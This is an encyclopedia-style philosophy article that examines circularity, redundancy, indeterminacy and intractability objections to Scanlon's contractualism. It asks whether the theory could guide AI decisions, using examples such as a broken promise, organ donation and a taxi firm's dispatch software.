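# Circularity, indeterminacy and intractability objections to contractualism as a guide for machine behavior

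## What contractualism says and what a machine would need from it

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. It starts from the idea that people should act in ways they could justify to everyone their acts affect. On this view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The word "contractualism" is also used more loosely for any theory that bases morality on an agreement, and in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* Scanlon expresses some regret at having chosen it. His theory rests on the reasons people have for and against principles, not on a real or imagined contract.

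Several groups of researchers have proposed versions of contractualism as a standard for AI systems whose decisions affect people. Some long-standing objections to the theory are directly relevant to that proposal. The circularity objection is that nobody can tell which rejections are reasonable without first judging what is right and wrong. The related redundancy objection is that whatever makes a principle rejectable already makes the act wrong, so rejectability adds nothing. Critics also say that the test often fails to single out one answer (indeterminacy), and that finding the answer would take more time, memory or information than any realistic agent has (intractability).

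### Breaking a promise to help a stranger

Suppose Ruth has promised to drive Owen to a job interview. As she is leaving, a neighbour she hardly knows comes out with a badly cut hand. He needs a hospital, and Ruth has the only car around. May she break her promise?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Contractualism*, quotes the definition Scanlon gave in 1998. It concerns sets of principles that are meant to govern how people behave in general. An act is wrong if such a set forbids it and nobody could reasonably refuse to accept that set as the basis for an "informed, unforced, general agreement". This doesn't require anyone to have actually agreed to the principles. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, gives two reasons for that. People disagree too much about morality for any set of principles to win everyone's consent, and some self-sacrificing people would consent to principles that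 treat them very badly.

In contractualism, a principle is a general claim that certain considerations are, or are not, sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Scanlon's principle for promises is roughly that if you have assured someone you will do something, and have good reason to believe they want the assurance and may rely on it, this is normally a conclusive reason to do it unless they release you. People have strong reason to want to give and receive such assurances, and anyone who finds the duty a burden could have avoided it by not promising.

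The word "normally" leaves Ruth's question open. To settle it, one compares versions of the principle from the standpoint of each person it affects, including someone who has made a promise, someone who is relying on one, and someone whom only a promise-breaker can help. A person in the neighbour's position could reasonably reject a version with no exceptions, because it would leave people in desperate need so that others could be on time. People in Owen's position could reasonably reject a version on which a promise lapses whenever breaking it would do a third party more good than keeping it would do the promisee. So could people in Ruth's position, since a promise that lapses so easily gives nobody any assurance. The version that survives lies between these two and says that a promise can fail to bind when breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need, so Ruth may drive to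 the hospital.

Scanlon does not think anyone can say exactly, in the abstract, how serious the need must be. If the neighbour had only a toothache, someone would have to judge the case. They would have to weigh the neighbour's gain against Owen's loss, and also consider how much an exception for toothaches would weaken everyone's ability to rely on promises. Scanlon therefore says that principles are often just schemas, which specify the kind of case and the kind of exception but leave open when the exception applies.

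The effect on everyone's ability to rely on promises also explains why Scanlon tests principles and not single acts. People have reason to want justified confidence that nobody will intrude on their home or private life, as well as freedom from actual intrusions. Small effects also add up. Scanlon takes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit the example of an act of pollution that shortens other people's lives by less than a minute each, which looks trivial until many people do the same. Duties can add up too. One small sacrifice for a stranger is a small burden, but a principle that required one several times a day could take over a person's life.

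Contractualism counts only some reasons as grounds for rejecting a principle, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) states three limits on them. The reasons must be personal, meaning that they concern how the principle affects somebody's interests. Owen can complain of missing his interview, but nobody can complain on behalf of the institution of promising. The reasons must also be individual, so each objection is one person's, and many mild complaints do not add up to a grave one. Finally, they must be generic. Owen may object as someone who relied on a promise, but not on the ground that he hates being late more than other people do.

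The bar on adding complaints together goes by the name of the individualist restriction, and it separates contractualism sharply from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness in total. In an example of Scanlon's that Suikkanen retells, an accident in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final leaves Jones suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would lose some pleasure, and a utilitarian who sums those losses may have to leave Jones where he is. But no single viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as his, so on Scanlon's view the rescuers must cut the broadcast. (Scanlon has since let the reasons on the opposing side count together in some cases, such as a choice between saving one stranger and saving five.)

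For Scanlon, a person can reasonably reject a principle if they have sufficient reason to refuse it after taking into account the opposing reasons of everyone else affected. He compares this with belief, where we can call someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence clearly supports without accusing them of a moral fault.

### When every alternative is worse for someone else

Owen loses something under the principle that lets Ruth go to the hospital, but he cannot reasonably reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of the reasoning. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else, then my burden is not a reasonable ground for rejecting the principle. Parfit worded the idea a little more cautiously, with a "much greater" burden on others, and named it the Greater Burden Claim.

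Suikkanen turns the comparison into something like a procedure, which identifies, for each set of principles, the strongest objection that any one person would have to living under it. People can reasonably reject the set if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally serious objection. The remaining set is the one whose strongest individual objection is weakest. In this form, the test is a search for the smallest maximum and looks nearly ready to program.

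Comparing burdens is complicated by the question of which burdens count. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If only the burdens of this one gift count, White can reject any principle that lets Grey keep the organ, and Grey must give it up. Most people think Grey would be admirable to give the organ but would do no wrong by keeping it. Scanlon replies that he never meant the burdens so narrowly. They include the general effects of living under a principle, and under a principle that moves organs to whoever would gain most from them, nobody could be sure of keeping their own. Even White could keep the organ only until someone else would benefit more from it, so he could not be sure of the extra years. Scanlon concludes that White's reason is insufficient, but grants that this "may be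 disputed". A duty to pull a drowning person out of a pond does not undermine itself in this way, because being rescued is just as beneficial when everyone has the duty. If the burden on rescuers is minor, nobody could reasonably insist on a principle that let them walk past.

The reply seems right about Grey, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped for a calculation. We now have to compare what it would be like for people to live under different general rules, rather than compare numbers of years of life, and no one can work that out from the facts of a single case.

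### What the theory is for

Scanlon wants contractualism to answer two questions, which he calls the question of content and the question of acceptance. The first is what moral wrongness is. A complete and consistent list of wrong acts would not answer it, because the list might only record what a society had drilled into its members. The second is why people should treat moral standards as normally overriding, both in their own conduct and in what they may demand of others.

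Scanlon's test answers the question of content. He answers the question of acceptance by saying that people have good reason to want to live together under standards that take everyone's reasons into account. One can tell anyone who complains that their objection was taken as seriously as anyone else's in justifying the standards. Scanlon concedes that some readers may find this foundation too weak, and says he does not see how to give a deeper one.

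Scanlon's view differs from David Gauthier's bargaining theory, in which moral rules are the terms of cooperation that self-interested people would find mutually advantageous. In Gauthier's theory, other people's reasons matter to me only if I happen to care about those people or their likely actions affect me. Scanlon's view also differs from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing who they will be in it. Scanlon's objectors know their own circumstances and seek principles that they can justify to everyone else.

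### Proposals to align AI by contractualism

Much of the work on AI borrows contractualism's general idea without holding strictly to Scanlon's formula. One line of this work goes back to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues against building AI systems to satisfy the summed preferences of many people. It proposes that each kind of system follow norms negotiated by the people with a stake in it, such as rules of the road for a self-driving car or a bar on harmful language for an assistant. The paper uses "contractualist" broadly enough to cover bargaining theories, Rawls and Scanlon, and much of its case is practical, since norms are easier to comply with than preferences are to infer, and easier to debate in public. It does lean towards a more demanding standard than mutual benefit, on which norms are justified to each stakeholder on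 grounds none can reasonably reject. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a language model writing out their stories, even though most users might enjoy it.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) consider two common targets for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give incomplete guidance and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's operation to the people it influences. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes instead. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* follows an earlier proposal of Gabriel's to have people choose principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil, partly because the public can examine a principle more easily than a huge dataset of individual choices.

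Marcos-Vidal and colleagues come much closer to building Scanlon's own test into the machine. They consider a social robot or smart assistant in a home, which might have to decide whether to disclose something private. The program builds arguments for and against an act, each normally based on one moral reason of one person, and then checks whether any of them defeats the opposing ones. The number of reasons on each side makes no difference. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose approximations to an ideal agreement that need less computation, though they assume that the agreement aims at mutual benefit rather than at principles that no one could reasonably reject.

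The objections to Scanlon are strongest when a machine must judge for itself what nobody could reasonably reject, because every gap in that test becomes a gap in the machine's judgment. When people negotiate norms in advance and the machine only follows them, people decide what is reasonable. The objections still apply, however, if the negotiators appeal to the same test.

### Four needs of a machine standard

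The dispatch software of a small taxi firm could face Ruth's choice. It has confirmed a car for Owen when the neighbour's request comes in, and no other car is available. The firm has told the software to follow Scanlon's test. The software can use that instruction only if the test meets four needs. None of them has to be met for contractualism to be true, because it might be a correct account of what wrongness is even if nobody could calculate with it.

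The software needs inputs that someone can state without already knowing the verdict. Travel times and the depth of a wound qualify, but the strength of the neighbour's reason to reject a principle is harder to state this way. Scanlon insists that the strength of a reason is a different fact from the hours of pain or years of life behind it and does not always vary with them, so someone has to supply the strengths separately. If the programmer sets them by asking whether it would be wrong to leave the neighbour bleeding, the software simply returns the programmer's own verdict. If the circularity objection is sound, there is no other way to set them.

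The test must also give an answer in enough cases, though not in all. Scanlon allows that some moral questions may have no determinate answer, because facts about reasons may not be fully determinate. A philosopher can leave such a question open, but the dispatcher has to act, since keeping the car in the garage would fail both customers. It could refer an occasional hard case to a person, but not one case in three. Two different objections cast doubt on whether the test can meet this need. The underdetermination objection is that the test, as stated, rules out every principle or permits several that conflict, which a designer might repair by adding something to the test. The indeterminacy objection is that there is no fact about which answer is right, in which case further computing won't find one.

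The machine has to answer while the neighbour still needs the car, using the hardware the firm owns. A full run of the test would compare many possible principles from every standpoint, including how living under each would affect everyone. Levine and colleagues say that working out their own ideal agreement may take resources that are not available. The intractability objection is the same worry applied to Scanlon's test. It would help if the firm worked out its principles beforehand, but if those principles are schemas, the machine would still have to do part of the work when the request comes in.

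Finally, other people must be able to inspect the machine's reasoning. This need follows from Scanlon's answer to the question of acceptance. If the point of the test is that Owen can learn why his objection lost, and that it weighed as much as anyone else's would have, then a bare "request declined" is inadequate even when the decision is correct. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cite transparency as a merit of their framework. The redundancy objection is most damaging here. If the neighbour's injury already explains why leaving him would be wrong, Owen learns nothing more by reading in the log that the neighbour could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Circularity is also damaging, because if someone chose the weights to fit a verdict, the log would show Owen a derivation that never took place.

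## Whether "reasonable" already means "morally right"

Scanlon's test depends on what people could "reasonably" reject, and critics have long suspected that the word already contains the answer. Scanlon gave them some grounds. In *What We Owe to Each Other* he called reasonableness "an idea with moral content" and acknowledged that this "invites the charge of circularity". The American philosopher Robert Adams quotes both remarks, and Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, gives perhaps the clearest statement of the charge. It has three premises:

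1. Anyone who applies the test has to judge whether it would be reasonable for somebody to reject a principle.
2. Such judgments are moral judgments, or rest on moral judgments.
3. An account that rests on moral judgments cannot explain what moral wrongness is.

If all three are true, the test cannot explain wrongness. Nobody disputes that the test needs judgments of reasonableness, so the argument is about the other two premises. Adams would see no problem if Scanlon offered only a way of telling right acts from wrong ones, because people may use everything they know about morality to do that. But Scanlon also wants to say what the property of wrongness is, and circularity would undermine that account.

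Adams's example is harmless free riding, in which someone breaks a rule that enough other people keep for everyone to benefit. For example, a man might cut across a newly sown lawn while his neighbours walk round it. The grass survives, so nobody can complain of harm. Scanlon holds that people could still reject a principle that lets him do this, because it is unfair. But some unfairness is too trivial for morality to forbid, so rejecting the principle on this ground requires judging that the man is unfair enough. If that means unfair enough for his act to be wrong, the explanation is circular. Adams thinks Scanlon's best reply is that the man is so unfair that people can reasonably require each other not to do the same. But Adams argues that this amounts to judging that it is right to impose the requirement, which is very close to judging that the man acts wrongly.

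Free riding suits the objection well because the only thing to weigh is the unfairness, whereas when Ruth's neighbour turns up with a badly cut hand, one can at least start by weighing the injury.

Contractualists defend against the crudest form of circularity with what Suikkanen calls the deontic restriction, under which nobody may reject a principle on the ground that the acts it permits are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the restriction follows from what contractualists take wrongness to be. Wrongness emerges from comparing everyone's complaints, so it isn't something that happens to an individual, as pain is. The entry treats unfairness in the same way, so someone who loses out under a racist principle objects to the weight it gives to race, and not to unfairness overall. This helps less than it seems to, because the same person might have lost just as much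 in a lottery, and we still need to know why losing out because of race is an additional burden.

Moral assumptions could enter the test through the word "reasonable", the list of reasons that people may use to reject a principle, or the weights those reasons receive. Suikkanen illustrates the danger with the difference between killing someone and letting someone die. If contractualists count objections only from people who already accept that difference, the test will endorse it, but they will have assumed the difference rather than explained it. Paletta, who defends contractualism, presents the problem about weights as a dilemma in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism* (2014). If the standard for weighing objections has no moral significance, the outcome is arbitrary, but if it does, the standard seems to be the real basis of morality.

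### A right to one's organs

In Parfit's example, Grey may keep an organ that would add more years to White's life than it would take from his own. A very short explanation would be that White cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ, because people have a right to their organs. Scanlon gives this as an example of what a contractualist must not say.

The claim may well be true, and it gives the verdict most people expect. It fails because the theory must also answer the question of acceptance, and Scanlon assumes that the bare fact that an act violates a right doesn't answer it. White can ask why he should accept a rule that costs him so many years. If Grey says he has a right to the organ, White still needs to know what a right is and why it should matter to him. Grey might say that a right is a protection nobody could reasonably reject, but White was asking why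 he could not reject it. If Grey says that rights need no explanation, he leaves the question of acceptance unanswered. If he says instead that White's objection counted as much as anyone else's, White can consider that reply without first granting that anybody has rights.

Rights still enter contractualist reasoning as background. *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Hieronymi's defence of Scanlon, quotes a passage about principles for helping people in need from Scanlon's 1998 book. Before we can say what such a principle requires of someone, we have to know what resources they are entitled to use. Ruth cannot owe the neighbour a lift in a car she has no right to take. Scanlon concluded that in assessing one principle "we must hold many others fixed". We can still test those others in turn. So a contractualist may take property rights for granted while assessing a duty to help, but may not assume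 a right to one's organs when assessing whether people have that right.

Hieronymi considers this harmless, because avoiding circularity requires only that the test not rely on wrongness, and it can still rely on other moral notions. That seems correct for any one principle, but it is less clear for the whole set, since every run of the test assumes some entitlements. In a society with badly unjust property rules, each rule might pass when people assess it while taking the others for granted.

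### Why a utilitarian cannot use the same formula

The implications of Scanlon's formula depend heavily on which reasons count as admissible. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a follower of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick who finds it self-evidently rational to aim at the greatest total pleasure. The principle of utility may require some people to bear heavy burdens for the sake of a greater total. Darwall asks why she can't say that it is unreasonable of them to reject the principle, since she thinks they have sufficient reason to accept it. If she can, Scanlon's formula, unchanged, leads to utilitarianism, the theory he meant it to replace.

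In 1982 Scanlon expressed doubts about moral properties that justify actions independently of any ideal agreement. Darwall finds this "not wholly satisfying", because it is unclear how such doubts rule out the utilitarian's idea of what is reasonable. A utilitarian could share Scanlon's doubts and still hold that idea.

Darwall's own answer starts from what it means to justify yourself to someone. If a friend asks whether you would go back to a campsite and you explain why you liked it, you have given your friend reasons. But it would be odd to say you had justified your choice to them, because they had no claim to a justification. To justify yourself to someone is to treat them as having the standing to demand a justification. Darwall takes the root idea of contractualism to be that everyone has this standing equally, so the only reasons that count are those that could support a legitimate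 claim on other people. An increase in total pleasure is not such a reason unless the utilitarian can add an argument connecting pleasure with what people may claim from each other.

He finds support in Scanlon's example of a negotiation over water rights, where a rich landowner controls the talks and resents any challenge to his holdings. The others could reasonably propose that everyone is entitled to a minimum supply, but doing so might not be rational, because the landowner could lose his temper and leave them all worse off. The landowner's temper affects the others' strategy, but not whether their proposal is reasonable.

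This does keep the utilitarian out, but it relies on the moral notions of a legitimate claim and a standing to make demands. She could fairly complain that Darwall has excluded her by his choice of list. It is also doubtful that Scanlon could accept this help. In his 2025 paper, he says that his answer to the question of acceptance would fail if it appealed to people's moral entitlement to treatment that can be justified to them. His answer is that living with others on such terms is appealing. Darwall had already objected to an earlier version of this answer, arguing that it may be desirable to treat people as having authority over us even if they don't have it.

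Darwall's foundation firmly excludes the utilitarian, but it openly relies on moral ideas. Scanlon's foundation avoids that circularity, but the utilitarian can still say that she finds a world of maximum happiness more appealing. Scanlon takes this reply seriously and suggests that John Stuart Mill may have offered "unity with our fellow creatures" as a rival reason to accept morality. He answers that maximising total happiness is not obviously a better way to achieve such unity than following principles that people can justify to everyone. The definition of "reasonable" won't settle this disagreement between two ideals of living together.

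### Sufficient reason within a specified range

Scanlon presented *Contractualism and Intuitionism* to a colloquium at New York University in October 2025. In it, he agrees that there may be a problem about moral content but denies that it lies in the word "reasonable". He says that what is reasonable for someone to do is simply what they have sufficient reason to do, given a range of considerations that the context specifies.

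People also use "unreasonable" as a moral criticism, for example of someone who plays loud music at three in the morning. On Scanlon's account, the criticism is moral because we assume that the person should consider the neighbours' sleep and give it a certain importance. The word "unreasonable" adds only that they have not responded properly to those reasons.

The contractualist formula likewise gets its moral content from "the specification of the relevant range of reasons" and from assumptions about how important those reasons are. The relevant reasons here are people's personal reasons. Scanlon grants that it is plausible to call two of his requirements moral conditions. The first is that everyone's personal reasons must be considered, and the second is that similar reasons of different people must count equally.

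Scanlon therefore denies that "reasonable" already means "morally right", but he admits that the list of relevant reasons and the weights given to them have moral content. This does not yet answer Adams, who wrote in 2001 that claims about which reasons are relevant, and how strongly they support something, are "morally normative claims". If anything answers Adams, it is Scanlon's further argument about what makes an account circular.

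That argument is that an account is circular only relative to its aim. An ordinary moral argument aims to settle whether some act is wrong and why. It fails if it assumes its own conclusion, but it may appeal to rights and duties. Scanlon's example is the intuitionism of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who explained right and wrong by weighing basic duties such as keeping promises and helping others. Ross's theory may explain less than one would like, because it takes these duties for granted, but that does not make it circular. Contractualism also aims to show why moral conclusions have authority. An appeal to the right to one's organs defeats that aim, but according to Scanlon a requirement to consider everyone's reasons does not, because people can see the attraction of living under it without already accepting any conclusion about right and wrong.

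### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

Scanlon thinks we can't work out which reasons are sufficient by first measuring the weight, or strength, of each person's reason. He doubts that we have any clear idea of a reason's strength apart from judgments about when it would be sufficient against some opposing reason. On this view, "balancing" is just a name for deciding whether certain facts are sufficient reason to reject a principle, given everything else that matters. If those decisions are moral, they don't rest on any more basic measurement.

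Critics can say that they plainly are moral. To judge that White's reason is insufficient, on this view, is just to judge how much people owe one another. Scanlon looks for reassurance in the fact that each person might one day need an organ and might one day be asked for one. The conflict therefore also arises within one life, where it is a matter of prudence. He sets out two questions:

- **Between persons:** Is the benefit of being able to demand an organ sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets other people keep theirs, given their reasons for wanting to keep them?
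- **Within one life:** Thinking only of myself, is that benefit sufficient reason to give up my own entitlement to keep my organs?

The question about one life is about prudence, not morality. If it had to have the same answer as the moral question, we could settle what people owe each other by asking what would be prudent for one person to choose.

Scanlon finds that they can have different answers. If the benefit is not worth the sacrifice even to one person thinking only of herself, it seems to follow that she cannot reject the principle for the sake of that benefit. The difficulty arises when the benefit is worth the sacrifice within one life. Suppose a rule requires people to give up an organ when doing so would shorten their lives by at most two years and give someone else at least twenty. Mira, thinking only of herself, has sufficient reason to accept the rule, since she might gain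 far more than she would lose. She also has sufficient reason to refuse it, so that she can be sure of keeping her organs. Suppose Mira prefers the rule and Tomas prefers the security. If Mira's reason were enough to reject any principle that lets people keep their organs, Tomas would lose an option that he has sufficient reason to want.

In Scanlon's terms, Mira has gone from choosing for herself to legislating for everyone. This brings in a new reason, each person's reason to want to decide for themselves which of two sensible options to take. Scanlon says this "undermines the reassurance". It does not prove that the question between persons is a moral one, since the answer could still be a plain judgment about which reasons are sufficient, but Scanlon leaves the matter open.

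The extra reason disappears when prudence clearly favours one option. Almost anyone thinking of their own life would accept a small risk of wet clothes in exchange for a claim to be pulled out of a pond. In such cases the comparison probably shows that no hidden moral judgment is at work. The comparison fails in closer cases, where a sensible person could choose either way and people most need a theory to guide them. It also depends on everyone being able to imagine themselves in both positions, and no one occupies both in a single life when the principle concerns what healthy people owe to those born with a hereditary disease.

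Paletta gives another defence of weighing reasons, in reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit had argued that all the principles that pass the test must have something in common, such as securing a certain level of happiness for the worst off, and that this common feature is the real moral standard. Paletta replies that they need not have a common feature, because what is reasonable varies with the setting. People could reject a principle that lets a judge favour her family in court, but perhaps not one that lets her favour them at home. This is a good answer to Pettit, who was looking for a single rule, but it does not help against Adams, whose objection applies just as much to many separate moral judgments.

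Scanlon has a further worry, which would remain even if none of these judgments were moral. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how the reasons for wanting secure possession of one's organs compare with the reasons for wanting to be able to demand help. A theory that uses this comparison to explain why Grey may keep his organ explains something clear by something unclear. Scanlon responds by asking what the alternative is. Someone who says it is simply a moral fact that Grey may keep the organ still has to tell White why he should accept that fact as a justification.

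### Which interests count at all

Before anyone can weigh an interest, they have to decide whether it is relevant. Suppose a father is choosing between staying late to revise a paper and going home, where his wife would like help with a project and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Scanlon uses this example to show that several reasons can add up for one person, and he later points out that the significance of these reasons depends on the family relationship. A stranger's daughter across town may want an audience just as much, but her wish probably gives the father no reason to leave his desk.

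Relevance therefore depends on the decision at hand and the relationships between the people involved, as well as on the size of a benefit or burden. Scanlon concludes that whether an interest is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question", and suggests that it could not be any other kind.

He does not think this makes the theory circular, provided that we can use contractualism itself to decide which interests are relevant. He believes we can in one version of the case of the television viewers and the injured technician, by treating the viewers' interest as an expectation that the broadcaster created. But he allows that this may not work in general. To find out whether we may ignore an interest, we would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets us ignore it, and to answer that, we would need to know which interests count as grounds for rejecting that principle.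 At some point someone has to judge that an interest is relevant without deriving that judgment from the test.

Scanlon concedes that the moral nature of relevance "weakens the explanatory power of a reductive view", meaning a view that derives right and wrong from individuals' reasons for wanting their lives to go one way or another. He still thinks treating relevance as moral is clearly the best way to understand such cases. The concession is considerable, because the claim to explain morality by something more basic was a large part of what contractualism offered over Ross's list of duties.

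### Which premises survive

The premise that judgments of reasonableness are moral, or rest on moral judgments, is largely true. Scanlon is right that the word "reasonable" has no moral meaning by itself, but he agrees that the list of admissible reasons has moral content. Weighing those reasons requires moral assumptions in some cases but not others. We can judge that a drowning person's reason to be rescued is stronger than a passer-by's reason to stay dry without making any moral assumption, but we almost certainly need one to judge that harmless free riding is unfair enough for people to forbid it.

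Adams mentions a version of contractualism that would make the premise false. In it, only well-being counts for or against a principle, so people could compare objections by asking how well various lives would go. Scanlon considered this version and rejected it as too simple to fit the moral facts. The lawn case illustrates the problem, since nobody could object to a free rider who harms nobody. Even this version would rest on a moral decision to count only well-being.

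The premise that an account resting on moral judgments cannot explain wrongness is too strong. Hieronymi says a critic would have to show that nobody can judge whether a principle is rejectable without first considering whether the acts it forbids are wrong. She thinks people can do this by considering burdens, the effects of general acceptance and the available alternatives. In hard cases, perhaps including assisted suicide, this reasoning can make people doubt their initial verdict, which could not happen if the reasoning merely repeated it. This is a good argument against the charge that the test is empty, but other moral beliefs, about fairness or entitlement, may still be what changes people's minds.

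A narrower objection survives. Contractualism explains wrongness partly by other moral notions, though not by wrongness itself, and it leaves those notions unexplained. Adams reached a similar view in 2001, when he suggested that Scanlon may have shown a structure that facts about what we owe each other must have, without explaining what wrongness fundamentally is.

The taxi firm's dispatch software has to decide whether to send the car to Owen or to the neighbour, which is a question for ordinary moral argument. By Scanlon's own standard, the firm may therefore give the software rights and duties to reason from, including ones that a philosophical account of wrongness could not use, as long as nobody chose them to fit the verdict.

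## Whether reasonable rejection adds anything to the reasons behind it

Once the taxi firm has programmed its software to reason from rights and duties, it may wonder why the software should also check what people could reasonably reject. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raised an early version of this doubt in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), using the example of torturing babies for fun. The cruelty of the act is an excellent reason to reject any principle that permits it. But an act that cruel already seems wrong, so it is hard to see what is added by checking whether people could reasonably reject the principle. In a passage that Suikkanen quotes in *Contractualism*, Thomson suggests that contractualists have the explanation backwards. She thinks "the patent wrongfulness of the conduct" explains why people would agree to forbid it.

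Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counted seventeen philosophers who had made versions of this objection since Scanlon's 1998 book came out. The explanatory version is that rejectability does not help explain why torture is wrong, because the cruelty of torture explains that. The motivational version is that rejectability gives nobody a further reason not to torture, because the cruelty is reason enough. The practical version is that nobody has to think about rejection to find out that torture is wrong.

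Suikkanen discusses the explanatory and practical versions together, as "procedural" redundancy, and in his later book he divides the explanatory version further. Critics may think that the contractualist explanation is backwards, circular or not fundamental, or that a better one is always available. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn raises the last complaint when he asks why, if people can reject his principles because they lead to vast inequalities of wealth, the inequality isn't what makes the principles wrong.

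### What wrongness is and what makes an act wrong

Much of the debate took place in the journal *Analysis* in 2003. In *Scanlon's contractualism and the redundancy objection*, Stratton-Lake (2003) argued that the critics had misread Scanlon. They assume that he offers rejectability as what *makes* acts wrong, in competition with cruelty or inequality, whereas Stratton-Lake took him to be describing what wrongness *is*. Worn brakes, for example, make a car unsafe, and to be unsafe is to be likely to hurt someone, but a mechanic would not list that likelihood as another fault to repair. In the same way, cruelty makes torture wrong, and for torture to be wrong is for people to be able to reasonably reject principles that permit it.

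This is a good answer to the explanatory version, but Stratton-Lake thought that the motivational version survived it, because Scanlon also held that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cruelty of torturing people for fun makes it wrong and is a reason not to do it.
2. Its wrongness is also a reason not to do it.
3. According to Scanlon, its wrongness is just the fact that principles permitting it are ones people could reasonably reject.
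4. So this fact about rejection is also a reason not to do it.

Critics can deny the conclusion and insist that the cruelty is the only reason. Stratton-Lake proposed that Scanlon stop claiming that wrongness is itself a reason. Philosophers call this a "buck-passing" account because it shifts the role of giving reasons from wrongness to the features that underlie it. Scanlon already held such a view of goodness. On this view, to call a book good is to say that it has features that give people reason to read it, and its goodness is not a further reason.

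McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, replied that the remedy does not work. They compared three statements:

- (A) The act is wrong.
- (B) Principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid the act.
- (C) There are sufficient moral reasons not to do the act.

On Stratton-Lake's reading of Scanlon, A and B state the same fact. If wrongness passes the buck, A and C state the same fact too, so B is just a "prolix" way of stating C. Stratton-Lake told McNaughton and Rawling in correspondence that he had asked Scanlon only to stop treating wrongness as a sufficient reason, not to equate A with C. McNaughton and Rawling don't think Scanlon can do the first without the second.

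Even if they are right about that, B might still be worth having if it were easier to check than C. In the same way, we can tell whether a whole number is divisible by nine by checking whether its digits add up to a multiple of nine, which is much easier than long division. McNaughton and Rawling also assume that "the reasons are the same in both cases", meaning that the reasons for keeping a principle that forbids an act are the reasons for not doing the act. This is true of torture but not of Ruth's promise to drive Owen to his interview. People have reason to reject a principle that lets promises lapse easily because they want to be able to give and rely on assurances in general, and one broken promise would do very little damage to that ability.

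McNaughton and Rawling also found a problem with the wording of the test that a programmer would soon run into. Suppose an act is wrong only if people could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Nobody could reasonably reject a ban that covers only gratuitous torture, and that ban permits murder for hire, so murder for hire would not count as wrong. Suppose instead that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject even one principle that permits it. People could reasonably reject a ban on whistling, which permits telling the truth, so telling the truth would be wrong. McNaughton and Rawling suggest that Scanlon may mean that some principle is rejectable *because* it permits the act. Stratton-Lake (2003) uses this wording in his response, *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*. McNaughton and Rawling find it easier to say that an act is wrong when some principle that no one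 could reasonably reject forbids it.

### Whether wrongness is a further reason

Scanlon may not need to give up the idea that wrongness is a reason. Ridge (2001) had already argued in *Saving Scanlon* that the critics overlooked the rule that grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, or "agent-relative", such as *my* pain or harm to *my* friends. The hardship of somebody at the bottom is such a ground, but Blackburn's vast inequalities are not. So contractualists do not simply add a step to a general reason against inequality.

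Ridge (2003), in *Contractualism and the new and improved redundancy objection*, used the same point against Stratton-Lake's remedy. As Suikkanen reconstructs the argument, the torturer's reason for torturing is that he enjoys it. The victim's agony is her reason to reject any principle that lets him. It isn't his reason in the same way, since he won't feel it, so we need to explain how her reason bears on what he should do. Ridge's explanation is that the torturer has reason to be able to justify himself to others. If he tortures her, he treats her as an object for his own enjoyment and shows everyone else that he is unwilling to live with them on terms they could all accept.

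Suikkanen sympathises with this argument but sees two difficulties. The first is that the victim in Thomson's example is a baby, who cannot ask for a justification. Contractualists may answer that the baby will grow up, or that a trustee could ask on its behalf. The second is that everyone seems to have some reason to reduce anyone's suffering, which is why it makes sense to give money to a charity that prevents torture. The torturer has that reason too, and he can act on it by stopping. Suikkanen suggests that this reason may be too weak to explain why he must stop. It is rational to give to the charity, but it is at least as rational to see a film instead, and nobody thinks the torturer is that free to choose.

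The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives contractualists a similar reply. Being tortured is morally much worse than getting the same injuries from a lightning strike, because another person inflicts them. This suggests that the suffering is not the whole reason torture is wrong, but the rest of the reason need not involve justification. A follower of Ross could say that the torturer has a duty of his own not to injure people, which is much stronger than everyone's reason to reduce suffering. That duty would connect the victim's agony to the torturer's conduct without mentioning rejection.

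Darwall, too, thinks that an act's wrongness is an additional reason not to do it, although he holds that our reasons for blaming someone are just the features that made their act wrong. *Compunction, Buck-Passing, and Moral Reasons*, a reply to him, argues that he has no adequate ground for treating reasons to act differently from reasons to blame, since compunction, the feeling that holds people back from doing wrong, belongs to the same family of attitudes as blame.

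Suikkanen's own argument seems more promising than Ridge's, because it attacks the assumption that every reason to reject a principle is also a reason against each act the principle permits. Driving drunk is wrong even on a night when nobody gets hurt. If everyone were free to do it, many people would be injured, and they could reject a principle that allowed it. On the harmless night, no injury counts against driving, so Suikkanen concludes that the driver's reason not to drive must come from the principle. A critic can answer that the driver doesn't know the night will be harmless, and that the risk is already a reason not to drive.

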